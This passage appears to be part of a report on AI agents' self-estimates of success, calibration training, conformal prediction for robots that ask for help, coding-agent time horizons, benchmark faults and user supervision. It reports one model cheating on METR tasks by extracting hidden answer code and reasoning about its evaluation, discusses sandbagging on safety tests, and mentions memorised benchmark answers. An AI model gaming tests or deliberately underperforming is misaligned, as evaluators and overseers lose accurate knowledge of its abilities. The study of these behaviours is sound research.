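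Rescaling can repair calibration by moving all the estimates towards the true success rate, for example by turning estimates of 90% and 60% into 37% and 32%. But as long as the slope a is positive, the estimates stay in the same order, so AUROC, which depends only on that order, does not change. If the model gives the same 90% estimate to a good patch and a bad one, no formula that uses only the estimate can separate them.

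The extreme case is to give every task the average success rate, as the flat forecaster did in the first section. Forecasting 35% for each of GPT-5.2-Codex's tasks would produce a Brier score of 0.35 × 0.65, or about 0.23, compared with 0.40 for its ordinary reviews and 0.31 for its bug-finding reviews. A developer who knew the model's past success rate would therefore have made better forecasts by using that rate for every task than by using the model's own estimates unadjusted.

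### What the error costs

Under the terms of Barkan and colleagues' contracts, such errors could lose an agent money. Suppose an agent expects to succeed 77% of the time, as Gemini 3 Pro did after its work, but succeeds only 22% of the time. It would expect to gain an average of $0.77 − $0.23 = $0.54 per contract, but would actually lose an average of $0.78 − $0.22 = $0.56.

If the agent rescaled its estimates to around 22%, it would decline every contract and lose nothing, but it would also give up the $22 it could earn by taking only the 22 contracts it can complete. To earn that money, it would have to distinguish those contracts from the rest, and Gemini 3 Pro's AUROC after an ordinary review was only 0.51, where 0.5 is chance.

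If a failure still costs $1 but the payment for success varies, an agent that believes it will succeed 77% of the time will accept any contract that pays more than 30 cents. If its true success rate is 22%, it needs more than $3.55 to profit on average.

Barkan and colleagues point out that overconfidence also limits some kinds of misuse. A failed step in a cyberattack can reveal the attacker, so an agent that could predict its failures would be more dangerous. A model might also sandbag, or deliberately score below its ability on a safety test, but overconfidence would make it miss its target score. For example, a model might be able to solve 50 of 100 questions but expect to solve 80, including those 50. If it aims to score 40 and spoils half of the 80 at random, it will get only about 25 right. Barkan and colleagues argue that current models would miss their target by enough for testers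 to notice, but they warn that calibration could improve quickly.

### Small and large models on terminal tasks

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compares GLM-5.2, a model with 744 billion parameters, with Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, two 9-billion-parameter models that can run on an ordinary computer. All three were tested on tasks done by typing commands into a computer's terminal, such as configuring a server or repairing a program. Tmax-9B is a version of Qwen3.5-9B with further training for such tasks. Each model estimated its chance of success from the task description alone. The researchers averaged five of these estimates per task and measured actual success over up to 32 attempts.

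| | GLM-5.2 | Tmax-9B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success, TBLite (100 tasks) | 73% | 55% | 42% |
| Overconfidence, TBLite | 13 points | 22 points | 38 points |
| Actual success, Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 tasks) | 62% | 32% | 22% |
| Overconfidence, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 15 points | 24 points | 41 points |

The small models were more overconfident mainly because they failed more often. On TBLite, GLM-5.2 predicted a success rate of about 86% and Qwen3.5-9B about 80%, but their actual success rates differed by 31 points. On one task, which involved a server that checks users' credentials, both models predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

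Qwen3.5-9B, the small model, sometimes correctly predicted that it would probably fail. On one task, it estimated an 18% chance of success and succeeded once in 32 attempts, while GLM-5.2 estimated 96% and succeeded 29 times. But when Qwen3.5-9B reviewed its own 32 attempts, it judged 31 of them successful.

Even GLM-5.2's estimates were not very useful as probabilities. Its Brier score on TBLite was 0.21, slightly worse than the 0.20 it would have scored by predicting its average success rate for every task.

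### Tests of newer models

Some of the largest errors occur on much harder tasks. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of solving. The researchers removed problems that already had solutions or were badly stated, which left 87. The model predicted an average success rate of 61.7% but solved only nine, or 10.3%.

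The mathematics is impressive, but the model's forecasts were overconfident, and the way it chose the problems probably made this worse. Even if its estimates had been right on average across all open problems, those above 50% would tend to include the ones that were too high, which is another example of the winner's curse.

The model's ranking of the problems was more useful than the probabilities themselves. It solved four of the 17 problems to which it gave at least a 75% chance of success, but only five of the other 70. The AUROC was 0.71, although with nine successes its 95% interval extends from roughly 0.5 to 0.9. A mathematician could reasonably use these estimates to choose which problem the model should try first, but not to predict how many it will solve.

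Newer models also differ in whether they overrate or underrate their work. In preliminary experiments for *AgentTime* (2026), Ofengenden and Andriushchenko had agents rebuild existing programs without seeing the original code, then estimate their score from 0 to 100 on hidden tests. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 overrated themselves by an average of 20 points. GPT-5.6 Sol also consistently overrated its work, sometimes estimating a score in the mid-90s when the true score was below 50. Claude Opus 5 usually underrated itself, typically by more than 10 points. Its true scores averaged about 97, which left it almost no room to overrate itself. On one program, Opus 5 and Sol both estimated about 70, but scored 7 and 14.5.

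Overconfidence tends to be smaller on questions with short answers. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 both had an expected calibration error of about 0.07, close to a human tester's 0.05. They answered about three quarters of the questions correctly, so their overconfidence could not have exceeded about 25 points. *Jev in Medicine* (2026) found GPT-6 Sol overconfident by 8 to 16 points on medical questions. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested agents that searched for answers and found that GPT-5.6 Sol was almost always at least 90% confident. Its stated confidence on those answers averaged about 98%, but only about 82% of them were correct. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and mildly overconfident when it was buried among other material.

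In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 to predict how proposed changes to a machine-learning program would affect its score. Opus 5.5 correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the changes, Fable 5.1 for 78% and Astra for 76%. All three underestimated large changes in the score. Astra and Fable 5.1 were no more optimistic about their own proposals than about those of other models.

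In the other test, agents estimated how long tasks would take them. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that Astra, Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol mostly overestimated their time across 222 tasks, whereas people usually underestimate theirs. A model can therefore overestimate both its chance of success and the time it will need, so developers need to check each kind of estimate separately.

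## Correcting a model's confidence and deciding when to ask for help

Rescaling can correct a model's average confidence, but it cannot help the model distinguish tasks it will complete from tasks it will fail. Training can improve both, because it changes how the model produces its estimates. A robot or software agent also needs a rule for deciding from those estimates whether to act alone or ask a person.

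### A reward for honest probabilities

Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training program makes highly rewarded responses more likely. The reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Damani, Puri and colleagues explain in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) that a lucky guess therefore gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and a confident error is penalized no more than admitting ignorance.

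Their method has the model state an answer and its confidence q, from 0 to 1. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

R = c − (q − c)².

The squared term is the Brier penalty. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being correct:

| Stated confidence | Reward if correct | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
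| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.45 |
| 100% | 1 | −1 | 0.40 |

If a model states confidence q in an answer that has probability p of being correct, its average score is p² − (q − p)². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer with the highest p and stating q = p.

The reward needs both the correctness term and the Brier penalty. With the Brier penalty alone, an answer that is 70% likely to be correct, given with 70% confidence, would average −0.21, while a wrong answer given with zero confidence would score 0. When Damani and colleagues trained a model with only the Brier penalty, it ended up giving empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, so it was perfectly calibrated but had zero accuracy.

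A logarithmic penalty can cause the same problem even when combined with the reward for correctness. A deliberately wrong answer then earns more on average than an honest one, unless the honest answer has more than about a 65% chance of being correct. When models had to predict the next draw from a random source with five outcomes, the model trained with this penalty declined almost every time, while the model trained with the Brier penalty predicted 34% of the draws correctly. On ordinary questions, the model trained with the logarithmic penalty did not have this problem, but it was slightly less accurate.

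### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one paragraph. They removed some or all of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that low confidence was often appropriate. They tested the model on new HotpotQA questions and on six other benchmarks covering trivia, common sense, mathematics and science. One alternative they tested was a second model, a classifier trained to predict whether the first model's answers were correct.

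| | Before training | Correctness reward | Correctness reward and classifier | Correctness and Brier reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, HotpotQA | 40% | 63% | 63% | 62% |
| ECE, HotpotQA | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| AUROC, HotpotQA | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Accuracy, other benchmarks | 53% | 54% | 54% | 56% |
| ECE, other benchmarks | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| AUROC, other benchmarks | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.68 |

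The model trained only for correctness was almost always at least 90% confident, and its confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Adding the Brier penalty improved both calibration and discrimination, and lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by only about one point.

On unfamiliar questions, discrimination stayed about the same, meaning the model could still rank its answers by how likely they were to be correct, but its percentages became unreliable as the calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.21. Developers could probably correct much of this error by rescaling the estimates on a sample of the new questions, if they know that the questions have changed.

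Most of the improvement came from the reward. Prompting the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier penalty had an ECE of 0.09 even without this analysis.

Other tests gave more modest results. In mathematics, the Brier penalty reduced ECE from 0.26 to 0.10, but the separate classifier reduced it equally well and was better at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones (AUROC of 0.78 versus 0.67). With the newer Qwen3-8B, the penalty only reduced ECE on HotpotQA from 0.36 to 0.23. All these models are small, and they answered questions instead of carrying out long tasks.

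### Training agents on the outcome of a whole task

An agent can be calibrated at every step and still mislead its users about its chance of completing the task. If it has a 95% chance of getting each of 20 independent steps right, and reports that confidence each time, it will complete the whole task only 36% of the time. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) makes a similar objection to using ordinary calibration error for long tasks, because one failed step can ruin the result regardless of the agent's confidence in the others. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) points out that an early mistake, such as choosing the wrong tool, can also leave an agent highly confident in a wrong result.

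In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) therefore trained an agent to estimate, at each step, its chance of eventually completing the task. The Brier reward compares this estimate with what happens. The agent used Qwen2.5-7B and worked in three simulated environments: household tasks described in text (ALFWorld), text adventure games (TextWorld) and online shopping (WebShop).

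| AUROC | ALFWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence before training | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Stated confidence after training on recorded attempts | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Step number and length of output alone | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Trained confidence, after removing the effects of both | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

In two of the environments, the step number and the length of the agent's output predicted success better than its trained confidence did, presumably because failing attempts tend to run longer. The last row shows that the agent had also learned something beyond these two measures, especially in WebShop.

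When Hathidara trained the agent on its own live attempts in ALFWorld, its expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12 without reducing its success rate. From the first step, the agent's confidence estimates could identify which tasks it was likely to fail, but they were much worse at distinguishing successful from failing attempts at the same task. The estimates are therefore more useful for deciding whether to assign the agent a task than for deciding when to interrupt an attempt.

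The tools an agent uses also affect its confidence. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared a small model without tools to versions trained to use them. On one set of factual questions, searching for information raised the average confidence in wrong answers from 88% to 95%. On one set of mathematics problems, running code lowered it from 97% to 89%. An agent calibrated with one tool may therefore need new training or rescaling when developers give it another.

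Xuan and colleagues also found a weakness in the reward of Damani and colleagues. Correct and wrong answers both earn 0 when the agent states zero confidence, which may make training unstable. They changed the reward so that every correct answer earns at least 1 and no wrong answer earns more than 0. A correct answer earns 1 + a(1 − (1 − q)²) and a wrong one earns −bq², where q is the stated confidence and a and b are positive weights. Stating the true probability of being right still maximizes the expected reward, but only if a and b are equal. If a were twice b, an agent with a 50% chance of being right would maximize its expected reward by claiming 67%. With calibration rewards, they reduced the ECE of search agents by up to 68% compared with other methods.

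### Conformal prediction

Suppose a person tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but the counter has both a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on it. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents a system called KnowNo for such situations. The robot's language model lists four possible actions, and the system adds a fifth choice, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a probability, and KnowNo discards the unlikely ones. The robot acts alone if exactly one option remains, and otherwise asks for help.

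The system sets the cut-off by conformal prediction, which works as follows:

1. Developers collect N calibration tasks and label the correct option in each.
2. For each task, they calculate a score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct option.
3. They choose an acceptable failure rate ε and sort the scores from lowest to highest. The threshold q̂ is the score in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.
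4. In a new task, the system keeps every option to which the model gives a probability of at least 1 − q̂.
5. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks for help.

If C(x) is the set of options kept for a new task x, and y is the correct option, the guarantee is

P(y ∈ C(x)) ≥ 1 − ε.

Suppose developers have nine calibration tasks and accept a failure rate of 20%. The model gave the correct options probabilities of 95%, 90%, 85%, 80%, 70%, 60%, 45%, 30% and 10%. The threshold is the eighth-lowest score, 0.70, so the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 30%. If the model gives the plastic bowl 55% and the metal bowl 35%, the robot keeps both and asks for help. If the model gives the plastic bowl 85%, the robot goes ahead. It would also go ahead if the model wrongly gave the metal bowl 85%, because the guarantee only limits how often such errors happen.

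The guarantee follows from how the scores rank. If the new task is like the nine calibration tasks, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. It therefore has an 80% chance of being one of the eight lowest, in which case the correct option passes. The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate.

The 80% is an average over all the sets of nine tasks that the developers might have collected. With one particular set, there is about a 7% chance that the true rate is below 60%. Ren and colleagues used 400 calibration tasks and a stricter threshold to be 99% confident of meeting their target. For a target of 85%, this means calibrating for about 89%.

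### How often the robots succeeded and asked

Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with a simpler rule that adds options, starting with the most likely, until the model's own probabilities for them add up to a chosen total. They set this total so that both methods would choose correct plans equally often. In one experiment, a robot arm sorted three toy food items according to a person's preferences, with a target success rate of 75%. In the other, a mobile robot handled objects in an office kitchen, with a target of 85%.

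| Task and method | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Tasks with a request for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Sorting, simpler rule | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| Sorting, no help | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen, simpler rule | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen, no help | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo met its target for correct plans in both experiments, but in the kitchen it completed only 76% of tasks. The guarantee assumes that the robot perceives its surroundings correctly and can carry out the chosen action. It also assumes that the person always answers correctly, but the remote worker in Austin sometimes answered incorrectly.

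The success rates do not show that the robot asked at the right moments. Without help, 62% of its kitchen plans were correct. If it had asked about a random 67% of tasks and always received the right answer, about 87% of its plans would have been correct (0.67 + 0.33 × 0.62), the same as with KnowNo. The comparison is somewhat unfair to KnowNo, because it only asks a person to choose from a short list, which may omit the correct option. Still, a robot that is poor at telling its correct plans from its incorrect ones can meet its target if it asks often enough. When Ren and colleagues replaced their model with GPT-3.5, which tended to favour certain answer letters, KnowNo still met the target for correct plans but needed help in 86% of tasks.

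Later systems try to reduce needless questions. *LBAP* (2024) combines the model's confidence with a check of whether an action is feasible. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the model itself to leave fewer options in the set, and reports fewer requests for help than the baseline methods.

A single target also counts all failures equally, whether the robot fetches the wrong snack or puts a metal bowl in the microwave. With calibrated probabilities, developers could instead weigh the harm of each possible failure against the burden of asking a question, as in the delivery example in the first section.

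### When the calibration tasks differ from real use

The argument about ranks requires the calibration tasks and the new task to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from the same distribution satisfy this condition. A distribution shift breaks it, so conformal prediction has the same weakness as the initial tests that developers use to estimate competence.

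In the example with nine calibration tasks, the robot keeps options that the model gives a probability of at least 30%. Suppose the robot moves to a workshop where the model gives the correct option a probability below 30% in half of the tasks. The robot then keeps the correct option only 50% of the time, although the developers' calculation still gives 80%.

The shift can also come from other agents. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) tested models that could see other models' answers. When the others all gave a wrong answer, the share of prediction sets containing the correct answer fell from 90% to 74%, even though the questions had not changed. On questions where the model had low confidence, the share fell from 87% to 47%.

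Developers can correct for some shifts by giving more weight to calibration tasks that resemble the new ones. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) does this by comparing the meaning of prompts, and it came closer to its target than the standard method on questions from unfamiliar subjects. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) deals with changes in the mix of task types. Such methods can help when hard tasks become more common, but weighting cannot make up for a hazard missing from the calibration set.

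### Adjusting the threshold from feedback

Online conformal prediction adjusts the threshold as results come in. In a basic version, the system updates q after each task by the rule

new q = q + η(e − ε),

where e is 1 if the set missed the correct option and 0 if it contained it, and η controls the size of the adjustment. With ε = 0.2 and η = 0.05, each miss raises the threshold by 0.04, which lets more options through and leads to more questions. Each success lowers it by 0.01. One miss therefore cancels four successes, so the threshold can remain stable only if about one task in five is a miss.

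This rule does not need exchangeability. If the threshold starts between 0 and 1, the miss rate after T tasks differs from ε by at most (1 + η)/(ηT), whatever order the tasks come in. With η = 0.05, this bound is 21 percentage points after 100 tasks and 2.1 points after 1,000.

The guarantee covers only the average over a long period. A robot that asked about everything in 80 tasks and then failed the next 20 would meet a target of 80%. The system also raises its threshold only after a failure. If the threshold is 0.70 and the model suddenly starts giving the correct option almost no probability, the robot could fail eight times in a row before the threshold is high enough to include that option. That many failures may be acceptable when a robot is sorting snacks but not when it is crossing a road.

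The rule also requires knowing whether each set contained the correct option. The person's answer reveals this when the robot asks for help, but the robot's choice may go unchecked when it acts alone. If the system updated its threshold only after requests for help, it would mostly record successes, lower the threshold and ask less often. Its unobserved mistakes would never raise the threshold again. The planner of Basich and colleagues has the same problem once it works unsupervised.

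Random checks can provide the missing feedback. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) compares methods by the feedback they require and proposes one that needs the correct answer only on randomly chosen tasks, each selected with a fixed probability. This method guarantees a limit on the miss rate after a finite number of tasks, even if an adversary chooses the tasks.

### Guarantees for tasks with many steps

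Ordinary conformal prediction does not cover a task with several steps, because each action changes the situations that follow. Ren and colleagues solved this by treating a whole task as one calibration example. They based its score on the lowest probability the model gave the correct option at any step. The resulting threshold keeps the correct option at every step in at least 1 − ε of tasks. The robot's mistakes don't undermine the guarantee, because a task already counts as a failure once the correct option drops out.

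This worked for sorting three items, but longer tasks leave less room for error at each step. If steps are independent, a 75% target for the whole task allows the robot to miss the correct option on 9% of steps in a three-step task, but only 0.6% in a 50-step task. The threshold must then let through much less likely options, so the robot will ask for help more often than the 58% of steps at which it asked with three items.

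Calibration also takes longer for long tasks. Labelling 400 examples took Ren and colleagues about 1.5 hours for single-step tasks and four hours for short multi-step tasks. An agent that edits software may take dozens of steps, with many acceptable actions at each. Developers could avoid labelling every step by applying conformal prediction to a single estimate of whether the finished work is correct. The number of results sent to a person would then depend on how well that estimate separated good work from bad.

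## Coding agents: test results and the autonomy they are given

Users of coding agents must decide how much of an agent's work to check, and the agent's own prediction of success is a poor guide. Most evidence about what these agents can do comes from automatically graded tests made up of many programming tasks. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, converts such results into a time horizon, which is the length of task an agent completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

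### From test results to a time horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR began by timing professionals, who had about five years' experience on average, on most of a suite of 170 tasks. They combined the successful times with the geometric mean, so a task that took one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. The tasks include picking out a certain type of file from four names (3 seconds), fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation (9 minutes) and making a trading program run 30 times faster (8 hours).

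Each agent then attempts each task about eight times, and the researchers fit a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the 50% horizon (the value of t at which the chance of success is one half), and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon at any other success rate p is h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

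On METR's original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% but only 27 minutes at 80%, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports. The curve has only two parameters, so these two figures determine all of it, with β at about 0.58:

| Human time for the task | Predicted success of Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 96% |
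| 10 minutes | 88% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |

These times measure a task's difficulty, not how long the agent runs. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### What each horizon would justify leaving unattended

A developer could give Opus 4.5 a task that would take her 4 hours 49 minutes, spend an hour checking the result, and do the task herself if the result is wrong. With a 50% chance of failure, this takes about 205 minutes of her time on average (60 + 0.5 × 289) and saves her nearly an hour and a half. A 27-minute task with a five-minute check and a 20% chance of failure takes about 10 minutes (5 + 0.2 × 27) and saves her about 17. Either horizon can therefore justify leaving the agent to work alone, as long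 as a failed attempt does no damage and her check reliably catches it.

Using the result without a check is harder to justify. It saves time on average only if the chance of failure, multiplied by the extra time lost by finding the fault later, is less than the time the check would take. The extra time must be below 5/0.2 = 25 minutes for the 27-minute task and below 60/0.5 = 120 minutes for the longer task. If a fault that reaches customers takes ten hours to fix, she should skip a five-minute check only if the agent succeeds more than 99% of the time.

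METR (2026) likewise warns against delegating every task shorter than an agent's 50% horizon, since some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. METR cannot measure horizons at such rates. By the 3/n rule, measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks of each length, and far fewer than 1% of them could be allowed to be faulty. The curve for Opus 4.5 would put its 99% horizon at about seven seconds, but METR has too few tasks to confirm this.

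The human times also come from capable people who are new to the code. When Kwa and colleagues tested agents on METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. A task that takes a contractor 4 hours 49 minutes might therefore take a maintainer between 16 and 58 minutes. A maintainer who needed an hour to check the agent's attempt would finish sooner by doing the work herself.

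A 50% success rate at a given task length can combine tasks an agent always completes with tasks it always fails. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying therefore helps less than knowing which tasks to keep. If GPT-5 succeeds half the time on the tasks with mixed results, a second attempt raises the share of tasks it completes from 50% to only 58%, compared with 75% if every attempt were independent.

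### How precise the horizons are

METR estimated Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR (2026) later enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, which raised the estimate to 5 hours 20 minutes and narrowed the interval to between 2 hours 50 minutes and 12 hours 9 minutes. Only five of the 31 tasks that should take people eight hours or more have measured human times, and METR relies on estimates for the rest.

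The shape of the curve adds a less obvious error. METR (2026) recalculated the horizons of a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, as if it had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. This hypothetical agent is strictly better than the real one, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours. A few failures on very easy tasks flatten the curve, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. For recent models, other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Part of the gap between Opus 4.5's two horizons may therefore come from the choice of curve.

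METR treats estimates above 16 hours as unreliable because its suite has so few tasks that long (five, according to The Decoder).

### When the agent cheats

In June 2026, METR (2026) found that the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended mostly on how to count cheating. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent program.

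| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | – |

METR considers none of these estimates robust. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

Counting cheating as failure makes the most sense for a user, because an agent that copies the answer to a test has not shown that it can do the user's work, where there is no answer to copy. But an agent that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly, so 11.3 hours may underestimate what Sol could do. A model that recognizes a test may also behave differently than it does in use, and METR observed Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment.

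### Code that passes tests but that maintainers would reject

Code that passes its tests without cheating may still not be good enough in practice. A software project's maintainers review each pull request, or proposed change to the code, before merging it. METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three projects in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark to review 296 AI-written pull requests for 95 of the benchmark's problems. Of these pull requests, 265 had passed the automated tests. The five models that wrote them ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written the code.

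To find out how strict the maintainers were, METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers would have merged only 68% of them.

The five models passed the automated tests in about 56% of their attempts, but the maintainers would have merged only about 21%. The maintainers approved only 68% of the human changes, and dividing by 0.68 to allow for this strictness raises the models' merge rate to about 31%. METR puts the gap between the test pass rate and the adjusted merge rate at 24 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.7, and concludes that roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not be merged. The adjustment assumes that the maintainers rejected good work by the models as often as they rejected the human changes.

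The maintainers rejected some changes because they did not fix the reported problem or broke other parts of the program. They rejected others that worked but were badly written or ignored the project's standards. Someone who needs a script for one afternoon may not care about style but will care if the results are wrong. In a project that people will maintain for years, poor code is a real problem even when it works.

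Each model had only one attempt and received no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review. METR therefore does not claim that the models were unable to write acceptable code. The result applies most directly to a team that merges whatever passes its tests, because nobody there would ask for a revision. It also covers only models from 2024 and 2025, and the maintainers worked without the projects' usual automated checks.

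In an earlier comparison, METR staff reviewed one model's work on 18 tasks. The human solutions to those tasks changed over 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the newer study. METR reports that performance also dropped substantially in the earlier comparison when reviewers judged the work as a whole.

### Faulty tests and remembered answers

Automated tests can also reject code that works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because OpenAI's model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

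In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests accepted only one way of writing the solution. One problem's tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that the problem description never mentioned. In 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description did not request. One problem described a single fault in a mathematics program, but its tests also covered two others. Many models fixed the described fault but failed the tests.

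If no honest solution could pass any of these 82 problems, an agent that solved all the others would score about 84%, but it could score higher if it had seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning included details from the release notes of the software it was repairing. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark. All three could reproduce the human-written solution or the exact wording of the description for some problems, so they must have seen these in training.

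Faulty tests lower an agent's score and memorized solutions raise it, so the two errors can offset each other. If an agent would correctly solve 80% of similar, unseen problems, but the tests reject everything it writes for the 82 faulty problems, it scores 67%. If it has also memorized enough to pass 31 of the faulty problems and half of the sound ones it could not otherwise solve, its score rises to 81%, which is close to its true ability only by luck. A model with the same true ability but a different training set could have a very different score.

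OpenAI's 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 often failed, so it is weak evidence about the other 362. METR's maintainers reviewed a small sample of changes that had failed the tests and found a valid change for only one of 27 problems. This is consistent with OpenAI's audit, because maintainers can reject working code as badly written and the audit deliberately focused on suspicious problems.

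OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which showed fewer signs that models had seen it in training. It later found similar faults in SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI attributes these faults partly to the tests, which programmers wrote to check one specific change, not to judge every possible solution. The faults could make the coding agents studied by Kaddour and colleagues look somewhat more overconfident than they were, because those agents were tested on SWE-bench Pro.

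### How users give a coding agent permission to act

A test score describes finished work, but a user also has to decide what the agent may do along the way. Coding agents usually offer three kinds of control:

- **Approval for each action.** The agent proposes a command or an edit and waits. This is the default in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and corresponds to verified autonomy.
- **Limited tools.** The agent can use only certain commands, files or network connections. For example, it might read a whole program but change only one folder.
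- **Automatic approval.** The agent acts without asking. This is supervised autonomy if the user watches and can interrupt, and unsupervised autonomy if she does not.

Approving each action protects users only if they read the requests. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, argues that people asked to click "OK" every few steps will stop paying attention. Claude Code also has an "auto mode", in which software decides whether an action may go ahead. Willison considers this better than constant requests, but notes that it would still have failed to stop the action in 11% of cases. He worries most about malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads.

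Limiting an agent's tools works even when nobody is watching, because an agent without access to the production database cannot delete it. But the agent may then be unable to complete its task.

### How experienced users change their supervision

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people used these controls, mainly between late 2025 and early 2026. In Claude Code, Anthropic could follow whole sessions and count the turns, where a turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.

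| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | about 9% |

The automatic approval rates are for users with fewer than 50 sessions and users who have reached about 750. Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. In other words, users move from verified to supervised autonomy as they gain experience.

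That fits the figures, but an interruption in 9% of turns does not show whether anyone was watching during the other 91%. About a third of interruptions supplied missing information or corrections, 17% came because the agent was slow or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help, so not every interruption corrects a mistake. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, and people who trusted the agent from the start may be more likely to reach 750 sessions.

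Anthropic had Claude classify individual actions by other companies' agents, and Claude found some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Both percentages are probably too high, because Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none. People therefore supervise agents least on complex tasks, where agents are probably most likely to fail. Claude Code partly compensates by asking for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, although Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code may not ask at the right moments.

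Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If these were spread evenly, a task with 100 actions would have a 55% chance of including at least one. They are probably concentrated in certain kinds of work, which would make it easier to require approval for them alone.

### Do agents have less autonomy than they could handle?

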